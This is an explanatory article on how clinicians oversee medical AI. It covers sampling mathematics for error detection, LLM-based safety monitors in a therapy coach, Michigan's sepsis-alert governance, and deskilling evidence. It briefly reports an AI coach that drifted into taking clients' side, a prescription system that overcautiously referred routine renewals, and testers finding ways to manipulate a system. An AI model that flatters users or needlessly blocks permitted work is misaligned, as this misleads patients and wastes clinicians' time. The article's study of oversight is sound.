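About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found ways someone might deliberately manipulate the system. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

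The pilot was still in its first stage after about seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. The wider programme has grown faster. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overcautious, though the state says it is in no hurry for that. Tuning would make the service more useful, but the first-stage results come from the more cautious version. If Doctronic loosens the system and then moves to the next stage, physicians will review less of its work while knowing less about how it performs. Michelle Mello of Stanford has a related worry, which she calls "scope creep": once people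 have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it a great deal with less scrutiny than it got at the start.

### How many cases do clinicians need to check?

Suppose that a share *p* of an AI system's decisions are wrong and a clinician checks *n* of them, chosen at random. Each case has a probability of 1 − *p* of being right, so the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

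1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, a clinician has to review at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) cases, where *p* is the proportion of decisions that are wrong. If 1% are wrong, the clinician needs to review 299 cases.

That assumes the clinician recognises every error. If they recognise only a share *r*, we replace *p* with *pr*. A clinician who catches half of the errors they see needs to review 598 cases, because only one case in 200 contains an error they would notice.

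| Decisions that are wrong | Cases needed if reviewers catch every error | Cases needed if they catch half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

A rule that reviewers must check a certain percentage of cases can be misleading, because the chance of finding an error depends on how many cases they check. If Doctronic's system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a 5% sample would be 50 cases, with about a 40% chance of including an error. A 10% sample would have a little under a two-thirds chance. If the system renewed 20,000 a month, a 5% sample would be 1,000 cases and would almost certainly include several errors.

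The same arithmetic applies to Utah's first two stages. If each of the first 250 patients makes one request and the AI recommends renewal for 72%, physicians will review 180 renewals. Even if none of these is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could be as high as about 1 in 60. After the next 1,000 patients, the total would be 900 renewals, and if none were dangerous, the upper limit would fall to about 1 in 300.

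This depends on physicians reviewing every renewal in the second stage, as the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare instead describes that stage as a check on 10% of cases. That would be about 72 renewals, and if 1% of all renewals were wrong, physicians would have almost an even chance of seeing no error.

Finding one error shows that the system can fail, but gives only a rough idea of how often. If a clinician finds one in 299 cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2%. The review may also come too late for the patient concerned. Someone with a 30-day supply of medication could have taken all of it before a clinician finds the mistake in a monthly sample.

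### Choosing which conversations to read

Random sampling is a very poor way to find rare but severe errors, such as a chatbot failing to respond when someone is suicidal. Grow Therapy, a US mental health company, has an AI coach that talks with clients between therapy sessions, helping them to practise skills and reflect. The company uses software to choose most of the conversations that its clinicians read. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervised 352,649 of the coach's conversations over about ten months.

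That is more than 1,100 conversations a day. At five minutes each, reading them all would take almost 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for about a dozen clinicians. A company with a network of 25,000 clinicians could perhaps staff this, but Scult and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. Approving each reply before the client saw it would also defeat the purpose of a coach that is available at night.

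A separate language model monitors each conversation for signs of danger. If it detects a serious concern, such as active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and turn the coach off.

Another model later scores every conversation for qualities such as safety, empathy and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then review some of the conversations. Those with a safety alert get priority, and the company samples low-scoring and unusually long ones at a higher rate. Reviewers also read a random sample of conversations that the software didn't flag.

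Their findings changed the system in at least two ways. Reviewers noticed that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need, so the company adjusted the model's thresholds. They also noticed that the coach was too quick to take the client's side in disputes with other people. The company concluded that the model increasingly adopted the client's view because it was given so much of the earlier conversation, and shortened the model's memory.

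Scult and colleagues say that later checks confirmed both improvements, and that the first change didn't weaken detection of real danger. They give no figures for either claim. Three of the five work for Grow Therapy. They also don't report how many conversations clinicians read, so we can't calculate how rare an error would have to be for them to miss it.

#### What targeted selection can miss

Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations that the software had flagged as in the others. Reviewing flagged conversations is therefore a good use of clinicians' time, but most of the poor conversations could still be among the rest. For example, if the software flagged 100 of 1,000 conversations, and clinicians would find problems in 20% of those and 5% of the rest, the software would have flagged 20 poor conversations and missed 45.

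Suppose the coach makes a much rarer error, failing to respond properly to someone at risk of suicide in 10 of 100,000 conversations. Clinicians who read 1,000 conversations at random have only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of these failures. If software flags 2,000 conversations that include 8 of the 10, clinicians who read half of the flagged ones will almost certainly find at least one failure, and will find four on average.

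The other two are among the 98,000 conversations that the software passed, so clinicians will never find them by reading more flagged conversations. They are probably the ones that clinicians most need to know about, because they show what the software can't recognise. A random sample is unlikely to include either, but it can reveal more common problems that the software misses, and it is the only part of the review that gives an unbiased estimate of how often the software wrongly passes a conversation.

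A company can also test for the rarest failures by simulating dangerous conversations. Grow Therapy tests new versions of its coach on simulated clients, including one who asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking more of their medication than prescribed. These tests don't require waiting until a real client is in danger, but they cover only the dangers that someone thought of.

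### Sending uncertain cases to a person

The AI can also decide which cases need a clinician. In a semi-autonomous design for prostate MRI, the AI handles the scans it is confident about and sends the uncertain ones to a radiologist. Doctronic's system similarly passes complex requests to a physician. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India. According to Vedadi and colleagues, it sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer, and this adds to the information the system can use.

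If an AI refers only the cases it is unsure about, clinicians spend their time where it is most likely to need help. This works only if the AI is rarely both confident and wrong. Suppose it handles 700 of 1,000 prostate scans by itself and sends the other 300 to a radiologist. If it is right on 97% of the 700, it still makes 21 errors that no radiologist sees.

A hospital could detect these errors by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans the AI classified with high confidence, without seeing its answers. If the AI were wrong on 3% of these scans, a sample of 99 would have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

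The hospital also has to choose how uncertain the AI must be before it refers a scan to a radiologist. Complaints are a poor guide to this threshold because the radiologists will notice every easy scan sent to them unnecessarily, as Doctronic's physicians noticed its overcautious referrals, but not the difficult scans that the AI handled without them.

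## What do clinicians do when they help govern AI in a hospital?

Clinicians who help govern AI choose which problems to use it for, define what counts as a correct answer when the hospital tests it, work out how many alerts their colleagues can handle, and help decide when to restrict it or turn it off. They rely on statisticians to measure its accuracy, engineers to trace faults in the data, and patients to explain which harms matter most. Clinicians seem to be much more involved before a system goes live than afterwards.

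### Choosing a problem and testing the tool

A hospital first has to ask whether an AI tool would change anyone's care. At the University of Michigan's hospitals, this is the job of the chairs of the Clinical Intelligence Committee, which reviews AI for patient care and hospital operations. Under Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, they meet the person who wants the tool, check that it is needed, and find out whether the hospital or one of its suppliers already has something similar.

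Clinicians can recognise a prediction that would arrive too late to be useful. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 3,766 hospital stays with sepsis at Michigan. In 84.8% of them, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment for possible sepsis before the patient met the formal criteria. An alert after that order comes too late, because staff already suspect sepsis.

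A tool can also predict the wrong thing. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, discusses a cost-based risk algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients. Cost is a poor measure of need if some patients get less care than others for the same illness. A statistician might confirm that such an algorithm predicts costs accurately and still miss this problem, so the hospital also needs people who know how patients get care or fail to get it, including patients themselves.

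The next step is to test the tool on local patients. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes silent deployment, in which the tool runs on live cases without showing its outputs to the staff making decisions, and the hospital compares those outputs with what happened to the patients. Because nobody acts on the predictions, a useful warning can't lead staff to prevent the outcome and then be mistaken for a false alarm. Michigan's committee can have a new model run this way for six months before deciding whether to put it into use.

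Whether six months is long enough depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a hospital admits 15,000 patients in that time. If 5% develop sepsis, it has 750 cases to test the model on. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 would give it only 15. If the model caught 12 of those, its sensitivity would be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%. Before the test begins, a statistician should work out how long it needs to run.

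Clinicians have to decide what the right answer was in each case. This is hard for sepsis, and Kamran and colleagues combined two official definitions of it. Engineers have to check that the software reads the right parts of the record. At Michigan, clinical analysts and engineers checked the accuracy of the study's treatment data by hand.

Results from other hospitals are a weak substitute for local testing. The sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Regulatory clearance doesn't replace local testing either. By December 2025, the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*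 (2026) found only three with studies of outcomes such as death or readmission.

### Setting the threshold and training users

Epic's model gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6.

Michigan researchers tested that threshold on patients admitted between December 2018 and October 2019, 7% of whom had sepsis. The model alerted on 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

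For every 1,000 patients, the model flagged about 180, of whom about 22 had sepsis. It missed roughly 48 others who had it. Checking each flagged patient for ten minutes would take a nurse 30 hours, or about 80 minutes per flagged case of sepsis.

A statistician can calculate figures like these for every possible threshold, but can't say whether a ward can spare 30 hours or what its nurses would stop doing to free up that time. Patients can help weigh an unnecessary blood test or course of antibiotics against a delay in treatment. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a reasonable balance might require about 60% of alerts to be correct.

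Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. That is true, but a higher threshold could only have increased the number of missed cases, so no threshold could have fixed both problems.

Users then have to learn what the tool is for. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, recommends teaching clinicians specifically how not to use it. Practising clinicians can identify likely misuses, such as assuming that a feverish patient is safe because there was no sepsis alert.

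At Stanford, 1,075 users completed a training video for the record assistant ChatEHR in its first three months of general use, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. A video is practical for that many people, but completing it doesn't show that someone can spot a wrong summary. Clinicians could test that skill by collecting real errors and asking new users to find them.

### How Michigan paused its sepsis alerts

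In the spring of 2020, nurses at Michigan reported that sepsis alerts had risen to a level that felt untenable, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson and colleagues report that the hospital's AI governing committee made the decision. Karandeep Singh, a physician and one of Finlayson's coauthors, chaired the committee.

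Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, to see how closely they matched the nurses' reports (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021).

| All 24 hospitals | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
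| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The nurses were right that alerts had increased, but it is less clear that the alerts had become less accurate. Two papers that share an author, Singh, explain the increase differently. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and explain that COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, a case of drift, which they call dataset shift. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more likely to trigger an alert for good reason, but they didn't test whether the alerts were accurate.

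The fall in patient numbers can explain only part of the change. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, and nothing else had changed, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, or about 14% of them. The other 410 alerts a day must have had other causes, such as sicker patients or false alarms.

The committee could justify a pause without settling this question, because busy nurses can respond to only so many alerts, even accurate ones. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis mainly for bacterial infections, so those responses may not have suited patients with COVID-19.

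The hospital apparently restored the alerts. In Piatek's article about the 24-hospital count, Singh describes the hospital's alert threshold in the present tense, and Kamran and colleagues do the same in 2024. Neither source explains when the hospital restored them or on what evidence.

### What the nurses could not see

The model had also been missing most cases of sepsis before the pandemic, as the test on patients from 2018 and 2019 showed. Nurses were unlikely to notice this, because a missed case produces no alert. The committee acted on the excess alerts, which staff could notice.

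Kamran and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020 and also found that its accuracy depended heavily on which predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

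By the last measure, the model did slightly worse than guessing (0.5). About 5% of all patients in the study had sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave a doctor almost no information. Some of the drop may be because any model has little data so early in a patient's stay.

The more worrying explanation is that the model was partly picking up clinicians' own suspicions. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they think a patient may have sepsis, and a model can learn that such orders predict it. A statistician may see an antibiotic order as an excellent predictor, but a clinician on the committee can point out that the doctor who ordered it already suspected sepsis.

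Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four US health systems. It also reports many alerts, most of them false, and large differences between institutions. A hospital should still ask which predictions were counted in these scores, because the old model reached 0.87 on the most generous measure.

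### Watching, investigating and withdrawing

Finlayson and colleagues divide the work on an AI system in use between bedside clinicians and a governing committee. Clinicians report changes in their patients or practice, and predictions that stop making sense. The committee monitors the system's accuracy, makes reporting easy, and tells whoever raised a concern what came of it.

Changes in medical practice are often hard to recognise from data alone. For example, many hospitals have adopted a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. An engineer sees the same troponin field in the record, but a doctor knows that a detectable amount no longer means what it used to. A statistician may conclude from a rise in recorded sepsis that patients are sicker, while clinical and billing staff may know that doctors began recording it more often when payment rules changed.

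Suppose a model starts giving odd scores after an update to the record system. Engineers can check whether the update changed what a variable means, and statisticians can estimate how many patients it affected. Clinicians have to read the records to see whether a wrong score changed anyone's treatment. Patients may remember something the records leave out, such as a symptom they mentioned that nobody acted on. Agyei's proposed framework for managing clinical AI includes telling patients about such incidents and giving them a way to seek redress.

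The committee can often restrict a system instead of withdrawing it. In Michigan's case, the committee could in principle have raised the threshold or silenced alerts for patients already receiving antibiotics. Engineers can say how quickly they could make each change, and clinicians can say which patients would lose most from it. During an emergency, a complete pause may be safer than a complicated, untested exception.

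### What a hospital AI committee can decide

The charter of Michigan's Clinical Intelligence Committee has unusually specific rules for approving new AI. Nine units have a vote, including nursing, radiology and pathology informatics, ethics, quality, and information technology. At least six must be represented for a vote to take place, and approval must be unanimous among the voting members present. A single nurse or ethicist can therefore block a tool, but one department could also block something useful to everyone else.

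The committee checks that the need for a tool has been demonstrated, that the tool has a senior sponsor and a technical owner, that it doesn't introduce bias, and that its makers have documented it well. Sponsors should get the committee's endorsement before they deploy the tool or ask for IT resources. A separate committee handles requests for extra funding.

The charter is much less specific about what happens next. It gives the committee no explicit power to stop a system that is already running, although the committee did so in 2020. Perhaps everyone at Michigan understands that it can, but an informal power may depend on who chairs the committee and whether colleagues listen to them. It would also be harder to use against a tool that is popular or saves a lot of money.

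Patients also have little formal say. The hospital's Office of Patient Experience can send a guest when the committee invites one, but no patient has a vote.

Members meet for 90 minutes a month and do other work between meetings. If a committee on that schedule oversaw 17 algorithms, the number the Mayo Clinic has released into its radiology practice, it could spend about five minutes on each per meeting, with no time left for new requests. So it needs other people to monitor the algorithms and report problems to it.

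Shah Lab describes a data science team at Stanford, made up of engineers, product managers and data scientists, that works inside the hospital's IT organisation and has direct access to academic researchers. ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, so a fault in it could affect many departments at once. A permanent technical team can investigate such faults between committee meetings, but clinicians still have to judge which ones endanger patients.

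### How much monitoring hospitals do

Most monitoring in radiology seems to be basic. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports on 2024 interviews with ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States. Most of their AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use. The most common monitoring method was to review old cases by hand and compare the AI's result with the radiologist's report.

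This is a sensible way to start, but it misses any AI mistake that the radiologist repeated, as does the monitoring in Moscow's mammography programme. The interviewees also described slow approval for sharing data, colleagues who didn't record errors consistently, and vendors who couldn't explain how to monitor their own products. Their governance groups varied widely in maturity.

The researchers looked for radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, and the interviewer already knew nine of the 16, so monitoring at ordinary hospitals may well be weaker. In a 2022 survey that the study cites, 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's. That is a percentage of respondents, so we can't tell from it what share of hospitals monitor their AI.

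International radiology societies prefer continuous monitoring and recommend re-evaluating each model at least once a year. An annual check would have come far too late at Michigan, where the number of alerts became unmanageable within about a month.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports an even starker result from a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after deployment. Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends at deployment goes too far, because a study of how a team built a model may end before anyone sets up monitoring, or may not mention it. Yesil's short news item also doesn't name the review, which makes the finding hard to check.

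Little research has examined which kinds of monitoring work. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 relevant sources, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. It found one guideline, which offered little detail on what to measure. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, also found limited evidence from systems in routine care. A hospital that wants to monitor its AI well therefore has to work out much of the method itself.

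### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that putting a clinician in the loop isn't enough. According to *Comment*, Duke Health's summary of their paper, people who oversee AI need knowledge of how it works, enough time to check its output, the authority to dispute its advice, and the ability to step in when something is wrong. A hospital should provide for these at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it.

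Michigan had the authority and the ability to intervene in 2020. A committee could decide to stop the alerts, and the hospital could turn them off and still treat sepsis in the usual way. Its knowledge was more limited, since nurses knew that alerts had risen but nobody on the wards could see how many cases the model missed. The problem came to light because nurses had very little time to assess each alert.

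The radiologists in the interview study mostly lacked time. Australia's aged-care assessors have met the person they assess and may know the tool's result is wrong, but they have no authority to change it. Utah's medical board learned about the prescription pilot only after it began, and could then only ask the state to suspend it. Grow Therapy's therapists come closer to meeting all four conditions for their own clients, because they can read the AI coach's conversations and turn the coach off. However, only the company can correct the coach for everyone.

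These cases suggest that the four conditions help identify what is missing, but meeting them does not guarantee good oversight. A committee could meet all four and still keep a bad tool because its chair championed it or because it saves money. Sterz and colleagues' list of requirements, by contrast, includes the intention to reduce risk. A hospital could guard against such conflicts of interest by having someone with no stake in a tool review its performance.

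Even a well-prepared clinician may be the wrong person to detect some harms. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, argues that human review of AI is more symbolic reassurance than real protection, partly because an individual reviewer can miss harm to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. For example, a doctor who sees one missed diagnosis can't tell whether the tool misses more cases in older Black women than in other patients. A statistician can look for this, but each group may have few patients, so several hospitals may have to combine their results.

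*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* proposes that patients should be able to question a recommendation, ask for human review and, where feasible, choose care without AI. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that a hospital should specify who reviews AI-assisted decisions, when, with what information and with what power to reverse them. Specifying this would show whether the "human in the loop" in a hospital's policy is a particular person with time to do the reviews.

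### Should some clinicians become AI supervisors?

In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) expect clinicians to move from practising medicine themselves to supervising AI, and want them to learn the skills this requires. They offer the framework as a viewpoint that still needs testing. Clinicians already do some of this work, but often on top of their other duties.

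The interview study recommends that a clinical champion lead each project, with dedicated time and a team from several professions. A hospital might also need a clinician to review samples of each tool's output, someone to investigate incidents, and someone on call at night who can pause a system. One clinician could do several of these jobs in a small hospital.

Suppose a hospital has 20 AI tools, and a clinician needs two hours a month to check a random sample of each tool's cases. That comes to 40 hours a month, or about a quarter of a full-time post, not counting incident investigations or meetings. A hospital half the size with the same tools would need almost as much time, because the number of cases a reviewer must check hardly depends on its size. Small hospitals would therefore need more clinician time per patient for the same assurance.

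This could leave patients at poorer hospitals with the least protection. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar warning from the legal scholar Nicholson Price that clinicians have little room for careful oversight when their work is rushed, and that rushed work is most common where funding is low. The interview study suggests that small hospitals share resources through regional imaging networks. A network could employ one supervisor for several hospitals, though that person would know less about each hospital's patients and equipment.

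It is also unclear who should pay. The interview study raises the possibility of compensating hospitals that put a lot of effort into collecting performance data for a vendor. This seems fair, since the vendor needs the data to improve its product. But a supervisor whose salary depended on the vendor might hesitate to recommend withdrawing the product. The hospital could avoid this by paying the supervisor itself and charging the vendor a fixed fee for data, whatever the data show.

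Specialised supervisors may be too far from the bedside. Most of the clinical units that vote on Michigan's committee represent informatics, and it was nurses on the wards who noticed the rise in alerts. Supervisors who still see patients would be more likely to notice such problems, and may also find it easier to keep the skills they need to judge the AI. But a nurse on one ward could not have seen that alerts were also rising at many other hospitals. The hospital needs both views, and a quick way for a nurse's report to reach someone who can look at the data.

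Supervisors may also lack the power to stop an AI system. Creating a new oversight post could then make matters worse by convincing everyone else that the problem is being handled. *The EU AI Act* advises healthcare facilities that people who oversee high-risk systems must have both the authority and the technical means to deactivate them. Wong and colleagues similarly hold that any health system using AI alerts is responsible for being able to assess and disable them quickly.

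A hospital could meet this objection by letting an on-call clinician pause a tool for a day or two and requiring the committee to decide within that time whether to restore it. Some pauses would be mistakes, and patients would temporarily lose the benefit of a good tool. That loss would be small for a sepsis alert that rarely adds to what doctors already know, but much larger for a tool that staff depend on, such as one that sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans. The hospital would need a tested way of working without such a tool before giving anyone the power to turn it off.

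## Do clinicians who supervise AI keep the skill to judge it?

Clinicians learn to recognise errors largely by doing the work themselves, and they do less of it when they supervise AI. They may therefore lose the skill they need to supervise it, a loss known as deskilling. The evidence is mixed. After experienced doctors in Poland began using AI with some patients, they found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before, but studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

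### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that people lose skills when they supervise automation is older than clinical AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed plant operators who monitor an automated process and take over if something goes wrong. Operators need practice to control a process smoothly, so an expert who has only monitored it for a long time may have lost that skill. They also have to take over when the process is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual.

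Knowledge also depends on regular use, and people come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to intervene.

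How much practice clinicians still get depends on how they supervise AI. A radiologist who checks every AI reading still looks at every image. One who checks only a monthly sample gets much less practice, and someone in a full-time supervisory post might get almost none. Training about AI probably can't make up for the lost practice, since errors planted in AI output still misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training.

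### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths on its lining. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI can help by marking possible growths on the live video.

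*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on days without AI in the three months after it. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

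Without AI, the endoscopists' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was better than on days without it but worse than before the endoscopists had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar decline in unassisted performance may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in randomised trials, which found an average gain of 8.1 percentage points over unassisted colonoscopy. If the unassisted endoscopists in those trials had already lost six points, AI would have improved on their performance before AI by only about two.

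#### Objections to the study

This was an observational before-and-after comparison, and every centre used AI at some point, so we can't tell whether detection would have fallen that winter anyway.

The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. But the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they couldn't fully adjust for differences in risk.

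The number of eligible colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The endoscopists' total workload may not have risen, because these patients replaced people who would have come for screening. The study has no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking, so it cannot show whether they hurried.

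Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean. The centre with the highest initial rate (39.7%) had the largest drop (12.1 percentage points). A centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, even without AI.

The study doesn't show that patients were harmed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was the same in both periods, and endoscopists found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a harmful effect.

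Even if AI caused the whole decline, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. This would be just as bad for a patient examined without AI, but attention might recover much faster than a lost skill.

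### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp (any growth on the lining) at least 5 mm across. Norway's quality register uses this measure because it doesn't require laboratory results.

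| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Detection did not change significantly in either Norwegian group between the first and last phases. For the experienced group, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

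The experienced Norwegians may also have relied little on AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been averse to using it. By contrast, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that in a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, AI raised detection whatever the endoscopist's skill.

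The studies also tested different situations. The Norwegians had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Poles were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once clinicians stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its AI, but most hospitals will keep theirs and need to know how well clinicians notice what the AI has missed while using it every day. The Polish study comes closer to their situation, although it too tested endoscopists only with the AI off.

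*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so the endoscopists regularly worked both with and without it. Their unassisted detection rate didn't decline. Those who started with a rate of at least 25% improved, while the others showed no significant change.

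Over three years, endoscopists can improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the participants included no beginners and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raise a different concern about the same data. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, so AI may have drawn their attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answers that these numbers are small and that endoscopists were unlikely to need AI to see the cancers, which averaged about 2 cm across. The team thinks the patients probably differed in some way the study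 hadn't measured.

### Trainees who learn with AI from the start

A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill that an experienced clinician risks losing. A hospital might not notice for years, because the trainee's results with AI could look excellent.

Results from the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists suggest that AI can help people without teaching them much. Their detection rate rose with AI, but it was about the same in the last phase as in the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists. The table shows a gain largely because three of the seven, all with low rates at the start, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they hadn't learned with AI from the beginning.

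*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) gives more encouraging results for people who learned with AI. It compared six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some without, on later colonoscopies in 6,000 patients. Those trained with AI had an adenoma detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher and spent 0.8 minutes longer withdrawing the camera. Training with AI may have taught them to look more carefully. But with only six people in the study, the AI-trained group may just have included better endoscopists. It is also unclear from the abstract whether the AI was off during the later colonoscopies. If it was on, the result is weak evidence about unaided skill.

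In a letter to the journal about the Polish study, gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) fear that trainees will learn to look for the AI's marks instead of polyps. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI.

Radiology trainees may have a different problem, because AI could take away the cases they learn from. In *Radiology AI training and assessment*, Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues (2025) predict that if AI reports most normal X-rays by itself, trainees in the UK will see fewer X-rays, and an unrepresentative mix of them. Someone who has seen few normal chest X-rays will find it harder to recognise an abnormal one. They don't measure whether this has begun to happen.

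### Losing confidence but not skill

Clinicians can also keep their skill but stop trusting it. Bainbridge noted that skilled operators benefit from knowing they can take over if they have to. A clinician without that confidence may give up a correct answer when the AI disagrees.

This seems to have happened in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, but the experiment was too short to show whether such a loss lasts. The Polish and Norwegian studies didn't measure confidence.

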